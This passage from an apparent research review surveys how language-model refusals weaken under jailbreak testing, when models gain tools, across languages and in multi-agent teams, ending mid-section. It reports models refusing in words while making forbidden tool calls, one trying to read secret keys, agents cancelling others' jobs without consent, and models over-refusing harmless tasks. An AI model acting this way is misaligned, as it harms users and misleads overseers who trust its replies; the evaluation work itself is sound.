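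An early refusal did not stop a persistent tester on any of the four platforms. The tests were run on products that people were using, while simulated conversations usually test a model without the account checks and other safeguards around it. GAO points out that the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

Four tests are too few to show how often this would happen. Even if each test had only a 50% chance of success, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all four succeeding. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tested each platform only once, assigned it at random to one of the two kinds of attack, and did not disclose which platform gave which result, so readers cannot use the results to rank the companies. All of the companies told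 GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

The tests also do not isolate the effect of a long conversation. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the investigation, the consultant Brinsa (2026) says that the prepared opening prompts failed on all four platforms and that the investigators then improvised in response to each system's answers. Their success could be due as much to skill and repeated attempts as to the length of the conversations. In English, Marx and Dunaiski's human testers, who could also adapt to a model's answers, got more harmful answers than scripted conversations did.

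Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the investigation and found that only three fell short of its current policy. If OpenAI graded them correctly, the plan may be a real case of harm that came mostly from responses that looked acceptable individually. But the three bad responses could have contained most of the plan's important content, or OpenAI's standard could be more lenient than GAO's.

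## Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse when it can act?

Models that refuse harmful requests in chat often don't refuse them once they have tools, and some refuse in words but make the forbidden tool call anyway. The drop in refusals varies so much between models that a refusal rate measured in chat poorly predicts how a model will behave as an agent.

### Words and calls

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow. The developer has given the model a description of a weather tool, so the model writes a tool call such as `get_weather(city="Lisbon", day="tomorrow")`. The program that runs the model recognises the call, looks up the forecast and adds it to the conversation. The model then writes its reply.

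The program running a model shows the model's words to the user and executes its tool calls, normally without checking whether the two agree. If a model writes "I can't share patient records" and also writes a call that retrieves them, the program retrieves them. A refusal therefore prevents an action only if the model also leaves out the call. A reader can ignore harmful text, but a payment or an email takes effect as soon as the call runs. Models often make their calls before their final reply, so a refusal in that reply may come too late.

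### The first tests of agents

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2025) found that models that refused harmful instructions as chatbots did not refuse them as agents controlling a web browser. Its test set, BrowserART, has 100 harmful tasks, many of them chat requests adapted for a browser. For example, a request to write a deceptive email becomes a task in which the agent must also send it. After people reworded the requests to get past refusals, an agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of the 100 tasks and one based on o1-preview pursued 63. Those two figures reflect both the browser and the rewording, so they don't show the effect of the browser alone.

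Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, wrote 110 malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Versions with less detail, or with a hint about which tool to use first, bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools, which have no effect on the outside world. In one task, the agent must find a forger and order a fake passport. The harmless counterpart is to report a lost passport to a consulate.

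Most of the score comes from fixed checks, such as whether the agent sent the email to the right address, so a muddled attempt earns only part of the marks. Many leading models complied with a large number of these tasks even when nobody tried to get around their safeguards. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggested that safety training may not fully transfer to agents. However, their test had no chat versions of the tasks, so it could not measure how refusals differ between chat and agent use.

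AgentHarm also scores refusal and harm separately. A judge model checks all of an agent's messages for refusals, because agents sometimes refuse only after running several tools. The two rates alone cannot show how often a model both refused and did harm in the same run.

### Refusing and acting at once

*Mind the GAP* measured that overlap directly. In February 2026, its researchers tested six leading models of the time as assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. The models had simulated tools and access to fictitious personal data. In each field, five harmful scenarios used known techniques for getting past refusals, and two made the harmful request plainly. The researchers also varied the instructions and wording, and ran each combination three times. This gave 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 with harmful requests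 and 3,887 with permitted ones.

For each run, let *T* be 1 if the model's final reply refuses and reveals none of the personal data, and 0 otherwise. Let *C* be 1 if the model attempts no forbidden call, and 0 otherwise. The measure is then

$$\text{GAP} = T \times (1 - C)$$

The score equals 1 only when the model refuses in words but attempts a forbidden tool call. In one pharmaceutical run, the model wrote "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols" while calling tools to query and export the protected data. Fixed rules determined which calls were forbidden, so this part of the scoring did not depend on a judge model.

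A model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero, so a low rate does not prove that a model is safe. The table therefore gives the share of harmful runs with no forbidden call, followed by the GAP rate in brackets. The columns are for three versions of the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before the conversation.

| No forbidden call (GAP rate) | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
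|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% (2%) | 95% (1%) | 74% (4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% (21%) | 73% (7%) | 16% (28%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% (4%) | 57% (5%) | 24% (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% (4%) | 38% (7%) | 50% (1%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% (8%) | 64% (6%) | 25% (9%) |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% (7%) | 60% (4%) | 15% (8%) |

With the tool-encouraging prompt, DeepSeek attempted a forbidden call in half of its runs, but its GAP rate was only 1% because it rarely refused in its text when it made such a call.

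The safety-reinforced prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, and to explain why it could not comply if a request seemed to break privacy rules. In 219 of roughly 4,500 runs with this prompt (about 5%), the model both refused and made a forbidden call. Every model did this at least once. Of these runs, 167 had one forbidden call and 52 had two. Nearly half came from the legal scenarios, where talk of privilege and confidentiality seems to lead the model to refuse in words without preventing the call.

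Refusing in text while attempting a forbidden tool call looks much more common when measured as a share of refusals. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its text reply in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Anyone monitoring only the replies would have counted all 266 runs as safe. With the safety-reinforced prompt, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

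Some of these runs may be less contradictory than they appear. The scoring used the final reply, which comes after the tool calls, so a model could have opened a file, seen that it held personal data and then declined to share it. That would be better than leaking the data, but an assistant without authorisation should not have opened the file, and with real tools the query would already have run.

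Other runs are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes redacted personal details in its reply but put the real values into a tool call. In one run, Claude identified the request in its written reasoning as an attempt to manipulate it, and wrote that it would not comply. It then wrote that the tools' own access controls would stop anything improper, and tried to read four secret passwords and keys.

In that run, separate software blocked the calls. The researchers added this software to a third of the runs, and with the neutral prompt it reduced leaks of personal data by 6 (Claude) to 31 (GLM) percentage points. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with it as without it, although a deterrent effect smaller than about ten points could have gone undetected. The software checks each call separately, so it would miss harm that a model causes by combining permitted calls.

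### How much the instructions matter

A few sentences in the system prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety-reinforced prompt but in 16% with the tool-encouraging one, which told it to call tools first and use as many as possible. Claude's rates were only 21 points apart. Results from a test with one system prompt could therefore be a poor guide to how a model would behave in a product with a different one.

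Only DeepSeek became safer when encouraged to use tools. Its average number of calls per run fell from 3.4 to 1.8, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs where it called a tool, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14% to 22%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from calling tools less often, and nobody has explained why encouragement reduced its tool use.

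The same issue makes Claude's lead hard to interpret. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. *Mind the GAP* attributes most of Claude's advantage to avoiding tools rather than to better judgement. But making no calls is also the right response to a harmful request, so excluding runs without calls removes many of Claude's successes. Comparing how often each model uses tools for permitted requests would help separate tool avoidance from good judgement.

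### The same request with and without tools

GAP compares a model's words with its actions in a single run, so it doesn't show whether the model would have refused the same request in an ordinary chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. They presented each request in three versions: as a chat message, with tools available, and with tools plus pressure to comply. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by requesting protected health data or filling in a required approval field with "skip_approval".

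Five open models each received 384 harmful requests in all three versions. Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of them in chat, or about 289. When it received those 289 requests with tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150, a conditioned failure rate of 51.9%. Chance alone would account for the loss of at most about a quarter of those refusals.

The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often each model made an unsafe call on requests it had *not* refused in chat.

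| Model | Refused in chat (of 384) | Unsafe calls on those requests | Unsafe calls on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 167 | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 292 | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 243 | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 256 | 10% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on other requests, so some of its safety behaviour transferred. Llama's rate was half as high on the refused requests, while Qwen's was only slightly lower. Model size was not a reliable guide to how much transferred, although Llama, which has five times as many parameters as Qwen, lost less than half the share of refusals that Qwen did.

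Command-R's low rate may reflect a general reluctance to use tools rather than safer behaviour. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. The rates may also understate how often refusal was lost, because the measure doesn't count harmful text. A model that described a fraud in detail without calling a tool would be counted as safe.

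Pressure to comply had less effect than the tools themselves. It raised the conditioned failure rate from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models. Safety instructions in the system prompt again lowered the rate for every model, but by very different amounts. Compared with a neutral prompt, they reduced it from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 23% for Mistral. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled the rate for Mistral and Command-R and lowered it somewhat for the others, so *Mind the GAP*'s finding that such encouragement usually makes models less safe may not hold generally.

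Only the tool versions of the requests named particular tools, so the two versions differed in wording as well as in access to tools.

### At which step does refusal weaken?

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues tested these changes separately in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026). They kept the text of each AgentHarm request the same and changed only what surrounded it. The first condition was an ordinary chat with no tools. The second added a system prompt that described the model as an autonomous assistant with access to tools but listed none. In the third, the model could see the relevant tools but was told to answer in plain English. In the fourth, it was told to carry out the request by calling the tools. Eight open models answered each request 24 times in each condition, eight times for each of three wordings of the instruction, which averages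 out much of the randomness.

| Refusal rate | Chat | Agent framing | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
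| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Describing the model as an agent had little consistent effect on refusal. Refusal fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, and fell further when the models were also instructed to act. The total drop from chat ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, although both refuse about 94% of harmful requests in chat.

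The visible tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop. Rodríguez and colleagues also tried a version in which the system prompt still told the model to use its tools, but the final instruction was to answer in prose. In that version the share rose to 35% to 88%. The higher figures partly reflect the conflicting instructions, so the lower range is better evidence for the effect of the tools alone.

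The measure of refusal also changed at this step. A judge model decided whether each chat answer was a refusal, but once tools were visible, a program checked whether the model had called the tools needed for the harmful task. This probably hides part of the drop in refusals, because a model could explain the harmful steps in prose without calling a tool, and the program would not count that as compliance.

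High refusal rates in chat partly reflect general caution. When given AgentHarm's harmless tasks in chat, gpt-oss-20b refused about 53% of them on grounds of harm, sometimes adding that it lacked the tools. Its 99.8% refusal rate for harmful tasks therefore overstates how well it tells harmful tasks from harmless ones.

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang and colleagues (2025) identified three other design features that can make agents more vulnerable: including the user's input in the system prompt, producing actions over several steps, and feeding the model a running record of its observations and actions. This is compatible with the weak effect of agent framing that Rodríguez and colleagues found, because they left the user's request where it was and tested only a single exchange. Chiang and colleagues also warn that tests on mock-up websites can mislead.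 AgentHarm and GAP have a similar weakness because their tools are imitations.

Rodríguez and colleagues also ran the models on AgentHarm tasks over many turns to see whether a single exchange is a fair test. Refusal rates in the two formats differed by only 6.3 percentage points on average. Much of that difference comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 7.5% of tasks in the single exchange and 31.6% in the longer runs. The other seven models differed by less than four points on average.

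The longer runs also used different prompts and tool descriptions. A run counted as a refusal if it ended in one, so the model could have made harmful calls before refusing, as in the GAP cases. When models did use a harmful tool, they met between 69% and 89% of AgentHarm's criteria for completing the task on average, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which met 46%.

Gupta et al. and Rodríguez et al. also measured the models' internal activity, which is evidence about whether a model fails to detect the harm in a request or detects it and acts anyway.

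### Tasks split among agents

An agent can pass parts of its work to *sub-agents*, other copies of a model with their own instructions. A sub-agent given only one harmless-looking part may have no reason to refuse, and the agent that combines the results may never have received the whole request in one place. Dividing a harmful task this way is like splitting it over several messages in a conversation.

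*Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* applied Broomfield and colleagues' idea, that requests with the same meaning should get equally safe responses, to models that can act. Its experiment split harmful requests across several files, which sub-agents read in some cases. It tested five models under 11 conditions each, and the results depended heavily on the model. Qwen3.6-Plus remained safe in all 11, while DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.591 in one condition with sub-agents, on a scale where scores near zero indicate little harm.

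Gemma 4 31B became noticeably less safe when one agent read all the files, but scored close to zero whenever sub-agents were involved. It may have refused more often with sub-agents, or it may have failed to combine the pieces. The second explanation would be another case of the competence condition.

### Teams that share a goal

Developers also build teams of agents that divide up legitimate work. Such a team can produce something harmful without any agent asking for anything harmful, so the relevant safety behaviour is noticing that the finished product will hurt someone and acting on it.

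*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine on the same jobs. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

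The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to either miss too many cases or overspend. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of those 28. Even a perfect program would have spent 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs written by a single agent, or about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

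The second job was to write a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So more capable models are not consistently better or worse in a team, and a good result on one job does not predict the result on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. A judge model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. A single agent's program caught more cases than a team's, by an average of 24 points across the models. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference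 to 4 points, and it was no longer statistically significant.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment did not assign the behaviours at random. The judge model also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. For the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only in Opus 4.7.

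A group chat helped in some cases, but having agents review one another's work generally did not, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole product, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis job, this brought teams back to the range of single agents. On the recommender job, a gap of 8 points between teams and single agents remained for Opus 4.6, while the gap nearly closed for the other models.

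The comparison treats the single agent's choice as the standard, although a team can reasonably choose differently when its goals conflict. But the transcripts suggest that the teams' choices were often not deliberate, since many teams never tested the complete program. Producing a cheaper program that misses more patients is also a different kind of failure from helping a criminal.

### Agents that serve different people

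Agents may also interact while working for different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. The study measured how well the group fared but did not measure whether models refused, so it is more relevant to harm from agents than to the transfer of refusal.

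The separate agents did worse overall in all four settings. In the clinic, they had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook any patients displaced. When facts about the urgent patients arrived over several calls, the single agent with GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 92.6% of cases and the separate agents in 56.9%. With Claude Opus 5, the rates were 84.6% and 70.2%.

In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's team missed, the patient had no timely appointment even though some agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information was often not the cause. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Both results resemble diffusion of responsibility, although these agents had no common goal to be responsible for.

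In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent, averaging 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than similar runs without it, so a measure of group success would reward behaviour that the affected users would probably object to.

The best remedy depended on the setting. Appointing a lead agent helped with the computing budget, but allowing only a lead to place group orders made almost no difference. Agents often placed a group order before reading a message about what another user needed, such as an early meal to fit a medication schedule. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which agents had failed to honour such a request. Opus 5's agents honoured 45.5% of these requests when nothing else was changed, and 73.1% when the software blocked checkout until the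 agent had read its messages.

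## How much of the measured gap is an error of measurement?

Most of the large gaps described so far are probably real, but measurement errors make their size uncertain and could explain some of the small ones. The errors don't all bias results in the same direction. A judge model that misses harmful answers in Japanese makes a chatbot look safer in Japanese than it is, while one that misses refusals makes it look less cautious than it is.

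### A joint test with human graders

Much of the evidence on these errors comes from a joint test run in early 2025 by a group of government bodies, including the AI safety institutes of Singapore, Japan and the UK. The group translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language then graded them too.

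On average, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, but all within about 10–15% of it. Attempts to override instructions caused the most failures, especially outside English. Of the 127 attempts where the Korean and English answers really differed, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

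When the models refused, they usually gave reasons or suggested a lawful alternative. In Farsi they often refused indirectly, by opening with an explanation or answering a more innocent question. The graders also found the supporting information weaker in Farsi than in English. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned against a request and then partly fulfilled it. An automated judge can easily mislabel both indirect refusals and answers that give a warning but partly comply.

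### Translations that soften the request

Machine translation often makes a harmful request milder. One English prompt in the joint test asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". If a grader judges the answer against the English prompt, helping with the milder request counts as a failure, which exaggerates the gap. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in Hausa, where human editors had to put the harmful intent back.

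Translation quality seems to have a modest effect where researchers have measured it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B in which keeping only the requests on which two translation systems roughly agreed changed the unsafe response rate by at most 2.4 points in any language. Translation quality also explained little in Zhang and colleagues' study of ten languages. Neither result rules out a larger effect in the 78 low-resource languages that Migone tested.

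### Judges that miss harm in some languages

In the joint test, the judge and the human graders disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In English they disagreed on no more than 5%. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, and this was the most common cause of disagreement.

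Japan's institute published the full counts for 400 Japanese answers from each model.

| Japanese answers (of 400) | Judge model's count | Human graders' count |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, unacceptable | 41 | 81 |
| Model 1, refusals | 67 | 152 |
| Model 2, unacceptable | 11 | 30 |
| Model 2, refusals | 150 | 224 |

The effect on a safety score follows from a short formula. If *p* is the true share of unsafe answers, *m* the share of those that the judge misses and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the measured share is

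$$p_{\text{measured}} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

For Model 1, the judge missed 40 of the 81 unacceptable answers and flagged no acceptable ones, so *m* is 49% and *f* is zero. The measured unsafe rate is therefore 10.3% instead of 20.3%. If the model were equally unsafe in English and the judge missed nothing there, Japanese would look ten points safer than English.

The same judge also missed more than half of Model 1's refusals. A study of refusal rates would have reported 17% instead of 38%, making the model look *less* safe in Japanese. So, on the same set of answers, a weak judge can hide a gap in unsafe answers and exaggerate a gap in refusals. Judges' mistakes also vary by language. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of an answer, while in Kiswahili it generally counted more refusals than people did.

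The true disagreement may be greater than these figures suggest, because Japan's graders could see the judge's verdicts and may have leaned towards them.

Other studies find that judges are less reliable in languages with less training text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review that covers more than safety, describes several studies in which judges agreed poorly with people on text in Bengali, Marathi, Odia or Punjabi. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked the harm labels of 163 Igbo answers through translation. The label changed from safe to harmful for 31 answers and from harmful to safe for 14, which suggests the original labels understated the harm.

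*IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that its judge agreed with native speakers about whether an answer was safe 81% to 84% of the time in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and describes this as reliable. That may be enough to detect a gap of 30 points, but the disagreement rate of 16% to 19% is larger than many reported gaps.

A stronger judge model reduces measurement error. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2, whose safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched those of human graders on 93% to 97% of 300 answers. Native speakers graded the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, but the graders used Google Translate for the other languages, so the check is weaker for those languages.

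### Answers too garbled to be harmful

In October 2026, Lemofouet and colleagues showed that a refusal rate can mean little in a language that a model can barely use. They sent 500 harmful requests in Hausa to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to four versions they had trained on Hausa safety data. All five models had a refusal rate of 100%.

The original model had not learned to refuse in Hausa. A judge model had to label each answer safe or unsafe, and Lemofouet and colleagues counted every safe label as a refusal, even when the answer was incoherent. The judge rated 96.2% of these supposed refusals in Hausa as low quality, and many were not refusals at all. When someone asked how to steal candles from a shop, for example, the original model described the shop and repeated words from the question.

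Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples produced real refusals more often, and the judge rated 45% of them as medium or high quality. After further training with direct preference optimisation, about 95% were low quality again. The refusal rate stayed at 100%, so one cannot tell from it whether a model had learned to refuse or could not write Hausa.

Lemofouet and colleagues also conclude that the final round taught the model more precisely *when* to refuse, because it refused fewer harmless requests. That conclusion is doubtful because their figures for harmless requests contradict their own definitions. The model refused only 9.6% of these requests and got at least half a point for every other answer, so its helpfulness score should be at least 45.2%, but they report 25.6%. The outputs they print after that round also resemble those of the original model. The finding about harmful requests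 doesn't depend on these figures, although it comes from one small model and a judge whose labels no native speakers checked.

The joint test had the same problem in Telugu, where graders marked many answers harmless because the answers were irrelevant to the question. One model also wrote over 75% of its answers to Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu safety score partly measures how it behaves when it replies in English.

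A model can also refuse fluently without having recognised any harm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, replaced letters in requests with lookalike characters and told four small models that the text was encoded. The models refused 91% to 99% of the harmful requests, but they also refused 30% to 99% of harmless requests on similar themes, so the high refusal rates on harmful requests are not evidence of strong and nearly equal safety. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both kinds, although in plain text it refused 92% of harmful requests and only 10% of harmless ones. The instructions around the request caused most of its over-refusal, since it refused 83% of harmless requests when those instructions accompanied ordinary text.

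Tests of agents need an equivalent check, because an agent that can't use its tools can do little harm with them. *V3AST-Bench* (2026) therefore scores an agent's safety on a task only if the agent succeeds at a harmless version of it in all four attempts. *HarnessRisk* (2026) leaves out runs with empty output or service failures, which would otherwise look like refusals.

### When the same model changes its answer

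*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels across their 20 answers.

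Counting every change of label overstates how often a model switches between safe and unsafe answers. On average the label changed for 24.9% of requests, but the share falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Across five runs, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests at the lowest temperature, where a model should always choose the most likely word, and for 13% to 24% at the highest. Some of the changes occurred because the judge gave different labels to identical answers.

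Random variation makes an average refusal rate less precise but doesn't push it in one direction, whereas it raises the conditioned failure rate.

Larsen's data limit how large this effect can be for Llama-3.1-8B. A single answer matched the request's most common label 92.5% of the time, so two runs can disagree on at most 15% of requests. Changes away from refusal should be as common as changes towards it, so the model should refuse at most 7.5% of requests in the first run but not the second. Since it refuses about 83% of requests overall, repeating the English test would give a conditioned failure rate of at most 9%. The lowest average in Migone's study was 21.9%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures Migone found, unless the models in that study are much less consistent than Llama.

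The number of attempts has a larger effect when one harmful answer is enough to count as a failure. *V3AST-Bench* calculates the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs drawn from four. If an agent fails in one of the four runs, that chance is 25% with one draw, 50% with two and 100% with all four. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) also found more failures in every agent it tested as it added runs.

Allowing many attempts per request inflates the success rate more when the scoring rule is lax. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 50 requests and counted a request as a success if any answer lacked a listed refusal phrase. The success rate was 100%, though some of the answers were incoherent. A comparison is fair only if both settings get the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule.

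### Different rules for words and actions

The government institutes later ran a similar test on two models acting as agents, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaking sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report average pass rates of about 46% and 23% in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, far below the 85.1% and 73.7% in the chat test. They warn that the models and tasks were different, but suggest the drop may still show that safety is harder for agents.

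The rules for passing also differed. In the chat test, an answer could pass without being a refusal, for example if it gave only harmless information. An agent with a malicious task passed only if it refused outright. Applying that stricter rule to Model 1's 400 Japanese chat answers would cut its pass rate from 80% to 38%. This is only an illustration, because some of the chat prompts were harmless and did not call for refusal. But the scoring rule alone could produce a drop as large as the one between the two tests.

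The agent test also combined safety with competence, because an agent failed some harmless tasks if it either refused or could not use its tools correctly. These failures affected about 30% of harmless tasks in English. Some translations caused further errors by changing a name in a task but not in the corresponding tool. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only for one of the two models. A difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, and each model attempted each task only once.

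Judging was also harder. One judge model disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the human graders in Mandarin. Some judges passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while the human graders counted that as partial compliance. Part of the increase in disagreement since the chat test may be due to a better method, because this time the institutes kept the judges' verdicts off the human graders' main sheet.

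A separate cybersecurity test by the same group shows why one attempt per task is not enough. The two models attempted each task in one set of 79 ten times. One model had both successes and failures on 49% of the tasks, and the other did on 57%. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Unequal scoring rules can also hide a gap. This probably happened in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, where an agent counted as safe if it explained how to commit a crime but didn't call a tool.

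### Which gaps hold up

Llama-3.1-8B's weaker safety outside English is one of the firmest findings, because three studies found it with different requests. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Llama's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell in Turkish, while Qwen2.5-7B's stayed about level with the same judge and translations. The judge may have missed some Turkish refusals, but neither that nor bad translation easily explains why only Llama's rate fell.

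Grok's higher rate of unsafe answers in English also appears to be real. A judge that missed almost half of the harmful answers in Bengali could have created this pattern, but Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed closely with human graders. Failures to understand explained almost none of the difference.

Migone's study is still good evidence that many models are less safe in low-resource languages, but not of how much less safe they are. Its ranking of the models was unstable even apart from these errors. The gaps Faruna reports in four West African languages are more doubtful, because the scoring relied on English refusal phrases. Apparent safety in the languages that models handle worst is also doubtful, including Olmo's low rate of unsafe responses in Amharic.

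Very small gaps are hard to interpret even with a large test. Neuwinger and colleagues found unsafe response rates for Qwen3.5-27B of 0.3% in English and 0.9% in Amharic. A judge that wrongly flagged one more safe answer in a hundred in Amharic than in English would create a larger gap. The regression in *RedVox* adjusts for differences between requests, speakers and models, but it can't correct for a judge that is stricter in one language. Researchers who test many languages will also find some gaps by chance. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which changed the language of separate parts of a request, none of the differences in the main analysis remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

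The evidence that models refuse less when they gain tools is strongest in studies that used the same requests with and without tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found an 84-point drop for Llama-3.1-8B, which is far too large to be due to chance, and they scored the two settings differently in a way that would have made the measured drop smaller. The difference between the two government tests is much weaker evidence.

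The damage from fine-tuning on harmless instructions is also too large to be noise. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe response rate rose by more than the largest difference between repeated training runs. Differences of one or two points between text and speech could easily be chance. Extra attempts probably inflate both the jump for past-tense requests and the rise over long conversations, but they cannot explain the steepest of those rises.

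## How is refusal represented inside a model?

Researchers can't tell from refusal rates alone whether a model has learned a general concept of harm or a collection of surface patterns. When a model's weights are public, they can also examine the numbers it computes between reading a request and answering it, and change those numbers to see whether the answer changes. They have found patterns in these numbers that control refusal in many languages at once. Refusal rates can still differ greatly between languages that share a pattern.

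### From a request to an answer

A language model converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, then revises that list in a series of steps called *layers*. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network processes the result. Each layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing it, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Its values at any point are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

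Studies of refusal mostly look at the end of the prompt, where chat software adds a few fixed markers after the user's message to signal the start of the assistant's turn. At those markers, the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything.

### What a direction is

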